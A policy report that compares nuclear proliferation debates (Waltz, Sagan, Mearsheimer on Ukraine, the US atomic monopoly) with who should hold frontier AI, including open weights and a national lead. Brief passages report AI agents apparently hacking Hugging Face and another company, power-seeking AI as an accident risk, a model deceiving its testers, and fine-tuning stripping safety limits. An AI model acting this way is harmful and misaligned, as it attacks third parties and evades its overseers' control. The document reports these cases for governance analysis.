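# How many holders a dangerous technology should have: wide possession, small clubs and international custody, from nuclear weapons to frontier AI

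## What it means to hold a dangerous technology

Some technologies can do so much harm that how many actors should be able to use them becomes a political question. Governments faced this question in 1945, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had to decide whether to keep them to itself, let others have them, or hand them to a common authority. They face it again with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, which a few firms in a few countries now build.

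Proposals for who should hold a dangerous technology take five forms, and often combine them. Under *wide possession*, many actors hold the technology and none can stop the others from having it. Under a *national monopoly*, only one state, or one firm under its authority, holds it. In a *small club*, a few holders keep the technology and work to stop others from acquiring it, as the nuclear powers do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under *international custody*, a body answerable to many states holds the technology or its essential inputs, and the states give up holding them separately, as an American plan proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Under a *verified ban or cap*, nobody may hold the technology, or nobody may develop it past a set limit, and there are checks on compliance.

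### Holding and access

In this report, a holder is a state, firm or other body that can use or reproduce the technology without anyone else's permission. Those who only have access use it on terms that a holder sets, and the holder can withdraw that access. Holding a technology and having access to it can look much alike while relations between the parties are good.

Germany has access to nuclear weapons but does not hold any. It is one of five NATO members that host American nuclear bombs, and German aircraft would carry some of them in a war. But the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs (NATO, 2026). Chatham House, a policy institute, points out that NATO itself has no nuclear weapons either, and that its three nuclear members each keep control of their own.

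Such an arrangement is only as reliable as the ally's promise. In March 2025, shortly before becoming German chancellor, Friedrich Merz said he wanted to discuss nuclear sharing with France and Britain. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributes such discussions in NATO countries to worse relations with Russia and the second Trump administration's rhetoric against the alliance. Britain falls between having its own arsenal and relying on an ally's. It owns its warheads and submarines, and NATO counts its force as independent, but its Trident missiles come from a pool it shares with the United States. It can fire them without asking Washington, but if the supply of missiles stopped, it would eventually struggle to maintain its force.

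Customers usually access AI models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive answers. The customer never receives the model itself. Cursor, a tool for writing software, has offered OpenAI's models to its users under a contract for this kind of access. In August 2026 SpaceX, which also develops AI and competes with OpenAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's maker. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it intends to wind down the contract, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) attributes the decision to a lack of confidence that SpaceX would follow the terms of service. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, as Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters.

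The damage to Cursor from losing OpenAI's models looks small. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder put OpenAI's share of its model traffic at only about 5 per cent, and users can still connect their own OpenAI accounts, on OpenAI's terms. But Cursor has other suppliers and an owner that trains models itself. A ministry that had built its work around one foreign developer's API would be much worse off if it lost access.

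### What a holder needs

An atomic explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, the split releases two or three more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. In a bomb the reaction has to finish in about a millionth of a second, before the heat blows the material apart. Natural uranium cannot do this because more than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons without keeping the reaction going. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the useful isotope.

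A bomb-maker can obtain the necessary material in two ways. The first is to enrich uranium by spinning uranium gas through a series of centrifuges until the share of uranium-235 is high, typically around 90 per cent for a weapon, compared with less than 5 per cent for most power reactors. The second is to leave uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. Every nuclear arsenal depends on these fissile materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Both routes require industrial facilities and equipment, which outsiders can look for or refuse to supply. Kristensen and Korda base their estimates of arsenals partly on how much fissile material each state has probably produced.

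Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think advanced chips are the equivalent for AI, up to a point. To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of data through these specialised processors, which adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until its outputs are good. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, put the cost of computing power, or compute, for many frontier applications at around 100 million dollars, and note that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The developer also needs skilled staff, who know which methods work at this scale and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Their knowledge is much harder to control than a chip factory, because people change employers and methods leak or appear in print.

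The comparison with nuclear material fails for model weights because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place at a time, whereas a file of weights can be copied perfectly and fits on ordinary storage devices. Running a model also takes far less compute than training it, so many more actors could run a frontier system than could build one. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, immediately becomes a holder of it. Klyman and Piliero say that such a model's safety limits can be removed cheaply by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. The downloader still lacks the means to train its successor, and running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. "Holding" AI can therefore mean having a copy or having the capacity to make the next model. Controlling chips does much to limit that capacity but very little to limit copies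 already in circulation.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Much of the argument over how many states should hold nuclear weapons depends on what the weapons are for. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a reply that would hurt the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The strength of the threat depends on how likely the weapons are to survive the attack. A state that keeps all its bombs at two airfields tempts its enemy to strike first, and in a crisis it has reason to use them before it loses them. A second-strike force, meaning weapons that could survive an attack and be used in reply, removes much of the pressure on both sides to strike first.

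Submarines are the usual means, since an attacker cannot easily find them. Kristensen and Korda record that France, Russia, Britain and the United States defended their missile submarines as stabilising for this reason. But they add that a modern submarine close to an enemy's coast can hit targets much faster than a land-based intercontinental missile can, which revives the fear of a surprise attack.

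Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that once a state has a secure second strike, one more warhead adds little, so the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their numbers. They leave open whether AI has a similar plateau, where getting further ahead stops being worth the risk. Klyman and Piliero say it has none, but they list this in a table of differences without arguing for it. The nuclear plateau is also less firm than it was. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Kristensen and Korda find that all nine nuclear-armed states are strengthening their arsenals.

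### Who holds what in 2026

Those nine are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they had 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026, with about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use and most of the rest retired and waiting for dismantlement. Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of the total.

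Nobody can count the holders of frontier AI with that confidence, because the frontier moves and there is no agreed definition of where it begins. In the United States the leading developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which has included Elon Musk's firm xAI since February. Fortune (2026) names the first three, along with Microsoft, as SpaceX's rivals in AI agents that write software. Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the Chinese firms trying to catch up. Europe has Mistral, in France, but Emery-Xu and colleagues ranked European AI a distant third in 2024. They also cite a 2019 list of nine key firms, six American and three Chinese, which does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The leading firms have changed since then but the two leading countries have not, which matters for any plan that begins by naming the members of a club.

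It is also unclear whether the holder is the firm or its government. An American developer can run its model without the government's permission, so by the plain definition the firm holds it. But firms are subject to law in a way that states are not. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as an opportunity for international control, since even countries with no frontier developers can fine a multinational that wants to sell to them. They expect the opportunity to shrink as governments notice how far they have fallen behind the firms.

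### Where control can act, and on which risks

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the dangers into three kinds. Accident risk is unintended harm from building or using the technology; their gravest example is an AI system that seeks power against its makers' wishes. Misuse risk comes from people who mean harm, such as a group that uses AI to design a biological weapon. Structural risk comes from how the technology changes incentives, even if it works as intended and nobody is malicious. For example, a state that fears losing its second-strike force to an AI-equipped rival may become more willing to strike first.

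The distinction matters for the number of holders because a regime can reduce one kind of risk without reducing another. Keeping a model from small groups limits misuse, but it does nothing to stop two large states from cutting corners on safety to beat each other.

They then classify forms of control by who enforces the rules and when the rules apply: during a technology's development, its spread to others (proliferation), or its use (deployment).

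| Stage | Professions and firms enforce | States enforce | An international body enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research norms, as at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA | Caps on technology, as in the Biological Weapons Convention | Inspection with power to compel, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Proliferation | Norms on what to publish | Export controls and non-proliferation treaties | International monopoly, as in the 1946 plan |
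| Deployment | Voluntary standards | National law, such as the EU's AI Act | International regulation, as in the World Trade Organization |

Rules that professions enforce on themselves have sometimes mattered a great deal. In 1940 the physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb. But the only penalty for breaking such rules is the disapproval of peers, and Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this can restrain a firm that expects a fortune or a state that expects a military lead. National law works better for deployment than for development, where each country fears that its own restraint will help a rival. For states' military programmes, that leaves four options, among which they do not choose: a club with norms of use, which they call NPT+; monitored limits on development; an international monopoly; and the dominance of one actor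 whose lead is too large for others to close.

Wide possession has no square in this scheme. It roughly corresponds to leaving the middle row empty and applying rules only to use. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect people who think the benefits are large and the dangers modest to take this course. The monopoly square covers two arrangements that any foreign ministry would treat as distinct, because the single actor could be a body that several states design together or a developer that outgrew its competitors.

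A state that does not know whether it will win a race has reason to accept limits that protect the losers, but it loses that reason as its lead becomes clear.

How well any of these regimes would work depends heavily on the technology. Verifiability is how easily outsiders can check that a party is keeping to the rules. Dual use means that the same materials, equipment or knowledge serve civilian and destructive ends, as when researchers at a small drug company used AI tools to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours. Diffusion speed is how quickly others replicate what the first holder achieved, and diffusion lag is the delay before they do.

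### The nuclear analogy

Researchers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Some study the first years after the discovery of fission, others adapt deterrence theory, and many propose institutions, most often an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Newer works borrow from the safety rules and liability law of nuclear power. Critics reply that the technologies are too different. Klyman and Piliero see two decisive differences. A nuclear programme has recognisable steps that serve only to make bombs, while an AI model has no separate harmful mode. Private firms also dominate AI development, having built 51 notable models in 2023, against two from governments.

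Hatz accepts most of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI but still defends the analogy, because she argues that much of its use doesn't depend on the two being alike. She says it provides a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and warnings about what fails, and makes bold proposals respectable because serious people once made similar ones. This is a sound but modest defence of reading nuclear history. Statesmen took international control seriously in 1946, but that is no evidence that it would work now. Her sample is also skewed, because she included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, which leaves out most people who looked at the comparison and gave up on it. And there was only one nuclear age, so nobody can tell from the record how much of its outcome was due to policy and how much to luck.

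## The case for wide possession

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz attributed little of the nuclear peace to luck. He thought the bomb had made its owners careful and would do the same for others. His position was less radical than the subtitle suggests. He preferred the slow spread of nuclear weapons to either no spread or rapid spread, because a new nuclear state and its neighbours need time to get used to their situation. He expected ten, twelve or eighteen states to have the bomb someday, but he did not want the United States to hand it out and never argued for letting everyone have it.

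### Waltz's argument

No authority stands above states, so each has to provide for its own security. Waltz argues that whether this leads to war depends partly on whether the available weapons favour attack. A state can discourage an attacker by defence, which makes the attack likely to fail, or by deterrence, which threatens retaliation. Nuclear weapons are very effective for deterrence because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army.

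A government that starts a conventional war is unsure whether it will win, but it can usually expect to survive a defeat. Waltz's example is the Crimean War, which Britain and France blundered into in 1853 and 1854 with vague plans, expecting an easy victory. A government can't be sure its own country will survive if it attacks a nuclear state. If a few warheads would do more damage than any conquest could justify, attacking looks like a bad gamble even when retaliation is unlikely. Waltz thought this explained the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

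A small arsenal is therefore enough to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had wanted to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Waltz called such estimates of what deterrence requires absurdly high. A poor state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals infer a larger number. To disarm it, an attacker would have to know how many weapons it had, where they were, and that nobody would move or fire them first. In 1962 the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the destruction of the rest.

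Since extra warheads add little to a secure deterrent, Waltz saw no reason for small nuclear states to start arms races with each other. Their threats are also easy to believe, because a small state only has to persuade its enemies that it would fight for its own territory, whereas the United States had to persuade Moscow that it would risk American cities for West German ones. For the same reason, a nuclear threat does not protect disputed land, and Waltz did not think Israel could defend the West Bank this way.

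As for reckless rulers, he pointed to Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who talked wildly but grew cautious when punitive action might have cost them power. "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule," he wrote. Much of the argument depends on that claim, which is hard to dispute as long as the owners of the weapons are rulers.

His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He credited 35 years of peace among the great powers both to nuclear weapons and to the division of the world between two superpowers, which made it obvious who threatened whom. That division ended in 1991 and the great powers still have not fought each other directly, which supports his case for the weapons, though scholars using statistics disagree about how much they contributed. But wide possession has never been tested. He counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and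 there are now only nine.

### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), the University of Chicago political scientist John Mearsheimer applied this kind of reasoning to a decision a government was facing. Ukraine had become independent in 1991 with almost 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. It sent the short-range ones to Russia in 1992, and the United States and its European allies were pressing it to send the rest. Mearsheimer thought this was a mistake. By his measures of population and industry, Russia was about three times as powerful as Ukraine, so a Ukrainian army could resist but would eventually lose. He argued that no Western state would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee, which left nuclear weapons as the only reliable deterrent.

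Like Waltz, he wanted only a few more nuclear states. He favoured secure arsenals for Europe's great powers, among which he counted Germany and Ukraine, but none for minor powers, which might be unable to protect their weapons from a first strike. He also accepted that widespread proliferation would give more people control of nuclear weapons and so raise the risk of accidents, theft by terrorists and irrational decisions.

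Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1994, in return for security assurances. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. In his 1993 article, Mearsheimer had named Crimea among the disputes that might lead to conflict. The economist Tyler Cowen called the article prescient in a March 2014 post on Marginal Revolution, *John Mearsheimer on Ukraine and nuclear weapons, in 1993*. Ukrainians' support for becoming a nuclear state again rose to 49.3 per cent later that year, according to a survey cited in Sinovets and Budjeryn's *Interpreting the Bomb* (2017).

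This history bears out his warning about Russia and his low opinion of Western promises. It cannot show that Ukrainian nuclear weapons would have prevented the war, because the weapons on Ukraine's territory never gave it a working deterrent. Sinovets and Budjeryn found that the authority to launch lay with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics. Ukraine's president was supposed to have a say, over a special telephone line, but Yeltsin allegedly issued a secret decree that let him act without Ukraine's input in an emergency.

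Mearsheimer knew that it was unclear who controlled the weapons, and he reported that Kyiv was developing its own command system. Until that system worked, Russia would have had a strong reason to attack. He answered that Moscow could never be sure Ukraine would not retaliate with a few warheads, but this assumes that Ukraine could have fired them. Anyone who now says that Ukraine should have kept its bombs is saying that it should have taken control of them in 1993, against Russian and American opposition, and is assuming that it would have survived the attempt. Budjeryn (2016), in *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?*, calls the popular version of the story a "facile narrative".

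Mearsheimer also predicted, wrongly, that Ukraine would probably keep the weapons whatever anyone else said. In Ukrainian and American archives and in interviews, Sinovets and Budjeryn found that Ukrainian leaders feared Russia and claimed the weapons as property their country had rightfully inherited, but thought very little about using them to deter anybody. At first most of them saw the missiles as a political liability that tied Ukraine to Moscow. Waltz assumed that a state with nuclear weapons would work out what they were good for, but few Ukrainian leaders did, which is why Mearsheimer's prediction failed.

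### Sagan's reply

Waltz reasoned about each state as if it were one careful person. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which takes its title from the 1981 paper, Waltz and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, debated whether this assumption is safe. Sagan argues that the weapons are handled by military organisations, whose habits and interests can override a government's good sense. He does not claim that anyone would gain from a nuclear war.

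Deterrence among new nuclear states needs three things: rivals must not strike while a state is still building its arsenal, some of its weapons must be able to survive an attack, and none may go off by accident or without orders. Sagan argues that the military makes each of these harder to achieve. Officers favour preventive war more than civilians do, because their training leads them to expect war sooner or later and so to prefer fighting while they are ahead. Without outside pressure, they may also fail to build forces that can survive, because shelters and hiding places compete for money with weapons that a service likes better, and because fixed routines reveal where weapons are. They also hide accidents, since the people who know about a near miss are often those whom a report would get into trouble, and this keeps other crews from learning from it.

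Waltz had dealt with most of these worries in 1981. He argued that an early preventive strike only delays a nuclear programme unless the attacker is ready to strike again or occupy the country, and that later on the attacker cannot be sure that no finished warhead exists. He judged that Israel's raid on an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981 had made Arab states more determined and more secretive. His view of soldiers was the opposite of Sagan's. He thought generals would be wary of nuclear war because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. He considered small forces easy to hide and control, and he was confident that new owners would look after their weapons, since a stray warhead could bring retaliation.

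This last answer misses Sagan's point, which is that a government can have every incentive to avoid accidents and still have armed forces that do not know how. The record on preventive war is better for Waltz, at least among the large powers. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's early nuclear programme, and neither did. But Waltz also quotes Francis Matthews, President Truman's navy secretary, who said in public that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Matthews was a civilian, which is a minor problem for Sagan's argument. His statement is a bigger problem for anyone who expects new nuclear states to be calm about their rivals, because he was a senior official of a stable democracy.

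Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. Waltz would not have accepted that standard. He wrote that the world would not end if weak states used nuclear weapons, and he expected the superpowers to stay out of such a conflict. He was weighing a small risk of regional catastrophe against the conventional wars and ruinous arms races that he thought the bomb would prevent. His position is coherent, but it depends on the damage staying local.

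### The argument for open weights

The argument for wide possession of AI draws more on constitutional checks and balances than on Waltz. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made an early version of it in a 2023 essay, arguing that strict licensing of powerful models would concentrate power and probably not make anyone safer. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a similar argument in a 2024 blog post quoted in Fortune (2025). He called open source necessary for a good future with AI, partly because it keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. By July 2025 he sounded less sure, and Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* included a promise to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

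He returned to the subject at length on 10 August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta said the same day that it was publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would publish those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, could be good to everyone, because people want different things. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they should lose. If everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He therefore thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. The fear that a few people could use AI to seize power is also the main objection to a single national holder.

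He adds that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its weaknesses and repair them. The comparison with AI models holds only in part. Programmers can find mistakes by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so outsiders have to test how the model behaves or study its internal workings. Having the weights lets them do this without the developer's permission. But users can also decline a repaired version, so a criminal who prefers the old model can keep it.

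The third benefit he claims is defence. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone has the same system, they can use it to find and fix the holes in their own software. He says Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, recently relied on such models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. A defender with a copy also does not have to ask a supplier for help during an attack.

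Much of what Meta offers everyone, however, is access to models rather than possession of them. The personal agents in the essay would reach billions of people as a service, and Meta commits to releasing only "some" open models. *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, a commentary from Serious Insights, objects that an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms does not give its user control over AI. Zuckerberg also does not want everyone who has a copy to have equal power. He says that society's defenders must always have more resources than its attackers, including more compute and sometimes better models, and he supports the American export controls on chips. Under his balance of power, many would therefore hold copies of a model, but their capacity to run it and to build the next one would be very unequal.

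In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that publishing AI research and code would mostly do good in the short run, and might make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he thought it would also bring competitors closer together as they approached advanced AI, so that a developer who paused to make its system safe could lose the race. Zuckerberg's essay suggests there might be little room for such a pause, since he calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and warns that delaying American releases by a month could be a serious risk.

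### How much of deterrence carries over

Waltz's argument only works if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. It also requires weapons that remain effective when a rival builds better ones. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, older battleships became obsolete because they had to fight other battleships. Waltz observed that this does not happen to nuclear missiles, because an old one only has to survive and reach a city. AI used for hacking looks much more like the battleships. The defender's system has to find a flaw before the attacker's does, and a model some months behind may not find it in time. The same is true of the superintelligent lawyers, since the better one wins. If small differences matter this much, rough equality among holders will not bring the calm that Waltz expected.

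Judging who is ahead will also be hard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that governments cannot count AI as they count planes and missiles. Two rivals might each think they had a good chance of winning, and one might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. Waltz's nuclear states are safe from this mistake, since anyone can see what a few warheads would do to a city. Zuckerberg wants as many competing agents as possible, but Waltz thought a world of several comparable powers was more prone to war than a world of two, because nobody could be sure who threatened whom.

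Small groups are a more basic problem. Waltz mentioned terrorists only to argue that if a gang can hide a bomb, so can a government. But a gang has no capital city to lose, so it is unclear what anyone could threaten it with. The law deters some criminals if the police can catch them. Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems. A laboratory can do this while the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot see what people do with weights they have downloaded. It would also see little in the "fully private mode" that Zuckerberg promises, which would hide users' information even from Meta.

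Waltz was not much worried about anonymous nuclear attacks, since no state could be sure of remaining unidentified. The list of suspects would be short, but after an attack with an open-weight model it could include anyone with enough computing power to run a copy. Even the owner of the attacking system may not know that it was responsible. Hackers broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that the hackers were probably its own AI agents, according to the technical report it published in August. A threat of punishment might have made OpenAI contain its agents better, but it could not have deterred an attack that OpenAI did not know about. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that one of Meta's models had also hacked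 another company, days before the essay came out.

If deterrence fails, wide possession can still be safe as long as defence keeps up with attack. This is at least plausible for software. Zuckerberg expects it to become certain once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure, but until then hospitals and power companies will keep running old programs with security flaws. In the meantime, he proposes giving the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems early. This is sensible, but it relies on a few holders having the technology before everyone else.

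The case for wide possession is harder to make in biology, because a group would need to design a pathogen only once, while defenders would have to recognise it, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, and get it to everyone at risk. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that AI could favour the attacker here, including non-state attackers. Zuckerberg acknowledges that there is little precedent, but he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would control physical materials and speed up the approval of new medicines, and he says the strategy should change if harmful cases begin to appear. A company can change its strategy overnight if it offers its model through an API, but it cannot get the weights back once it has published them. A contagious disease would also spread beyond one region, whereas Waltz expected a small nuclear war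 to stay within one.

Deterrence should survive best between states. A government that traces a crippling cyberattack to another government can retaliate with sanctions or bombs, but it doesn't need a frontier model to do so. AI might even weaken the threat of retaliation. Rendall and colleagues describe a worry that it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, though they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to work.

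A state with its own copy of a capable model does not depend on a foreign supplier that could cut off its access, as OpenAI is doing to Cursor. This reason for wide possession does not depend on deterrence, and it is most convincing for models that could not do catastrophic harm in anyone's hands.

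## The case for a single national holder

Supporters of a national monopoly would deny other countries that independence. They think one careful holder is safer than several that have to keep up with each other. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949.

### The American monopoly

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, was the most confident supporter of an American monopoly on the bomb. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), he wrote in April that the country would be much safer, and world peace much more likely, if the United States kept its lead. Two days later, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Harry Truman that no other nation could catch up for some years, but that America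 was practically certain to lose its position eventually.

At this stage the monopoly was partly British. Britain had helped push the Americans into a full-scale programme, and Winston Churchill wanted the two countries to keep the bomb to themselves after the war. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes an agreement of August 1943 that neither would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In September 1944 Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt also promised each other full collaboration after the defeat of Japan. The Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) gives the text, under which the collaboration could end only by joint agreement. Roosevelt did not show this second agreement to his advisers, and Truman had not heard of it when he became president.

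Congress ended the collaboration without asking Britain. In polls from September 1945 cited by the Department of Energy, about 70 per cent of the public and more than 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 stopped the government from sharing them with any foreign country, including Britain. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, did not know about the wartime promises. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Britain might have built one anyway, but the Act left it with no other way to get one.

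Groves also tried to control the supply of raw material. In 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium around the world, as well as thorium, a metal from which a reactor can make fissile uranium. According to the Nuclear Museum, Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo in 1945, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union. During the war, all the uranium bought for the two countries' joint account went to the United States. The British complained in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* that this left them without a reserve.

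In December 1945 Groves reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945) that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of countries then producing uranium. But they had only 35 per cent of the large, low-grade deposits that a country could mine if it ignored the expense. The rest were in Russia and Argentina. Groves admitted that complete control was impossible, but thought the Soviet Union could probably not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin did disregard them, and he had the interior ministry, which also ran the labour camps, manage the nuclear sites.

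### How long it would last

American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb within a few years. Bush also warned Stimson that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive Moscow to extraordinary efforts. Groves expected the monopoly to last for decades. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, hoped to use it to make the Soviets "more manageable", in the Department of Energy's phrase. From 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA in 1947, was responsible for the forecasts.

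| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1944 | Bush and Conant | In three or four years |
| Spring 1945 | Groves | In twenty years |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
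| 24 August 1949 | Office of Reports and Estimates | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Bush and Conant had come closest to predicting the date, and the specialists' forecasts got worse as they gathered more information. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes much of the error to the analysts' faith in their uranium figures. Soviet ore was poor, often containing only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the best ore available to the Americans contained at least 50 per cent. The analysts believed that the Combined Development Trust's purchases and Western export controls had cut off other sources, so they treated the known Soviet reserves as the most uranium the Soviets could have.

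The analysts held to this view even when they had good evidence against it. In January 1947 reports showed that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, was useful only for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts worked out that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that the programme must be going badly because they believed the Soviets could not have enough ore to feed them. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

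The office also based its timetable on the American programme, though the Soviets had advantages the Americans had lacked: spies in the Manhattan Project, information the Americans had published, and the certainty that a bomb would work. A July 1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive even mentions signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium. On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, the CIA's analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, according to the National Security Archive.

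### Preventive war

A country that expects to lose its monopoly has a reason to use it while it lasts. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would let only firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control, which it was then refusing in the negotiations over the Baruch Plan.

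The military case was weaker than it sounded. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and roughly 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the existing plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or prevent the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. NSC 68, the American strategy paper of April 1950, used a similar argument to reject preventive war, and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 also thought they still had years to decide.

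The American nuclear monopoly also did not make the Soviets more manageable. In 1948, while only the United States had the bomb, they backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The American bomb may have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, but it did not give Washington the power to dictate terms elsewhere.

### Why an AI lead might be different

A lead in AI might grow by itself if AI systems became able to do AI research, whereas America's nuclear lead could not, because bombs cannot design better bombs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. If this made overall progress only ten times faster, the developer would do a decade of work in a year. A rival that started the year 12 months behind would end it ten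 years behind, unless it had stolen the results or reached the same point itself.

This is the main reason to think a second monopoly could achieve what the first did not. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete hard for such a lead, partly for safety. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says a country comfortably ahead could "cash in" some of its lead and put extra work into making its systems safe. A developer two years ahead can stop for six months to find out why a model is deceiving its testers, but one two months ahead probably can't. Rivals with no hope of catching up would also have less reason to take risks, and Washington could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

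The absence of a rival can make people more cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that some Manhattan Project scientists feared their first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million. Germany had surrendered before the test, so there was no rival to beat. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of their own systems.

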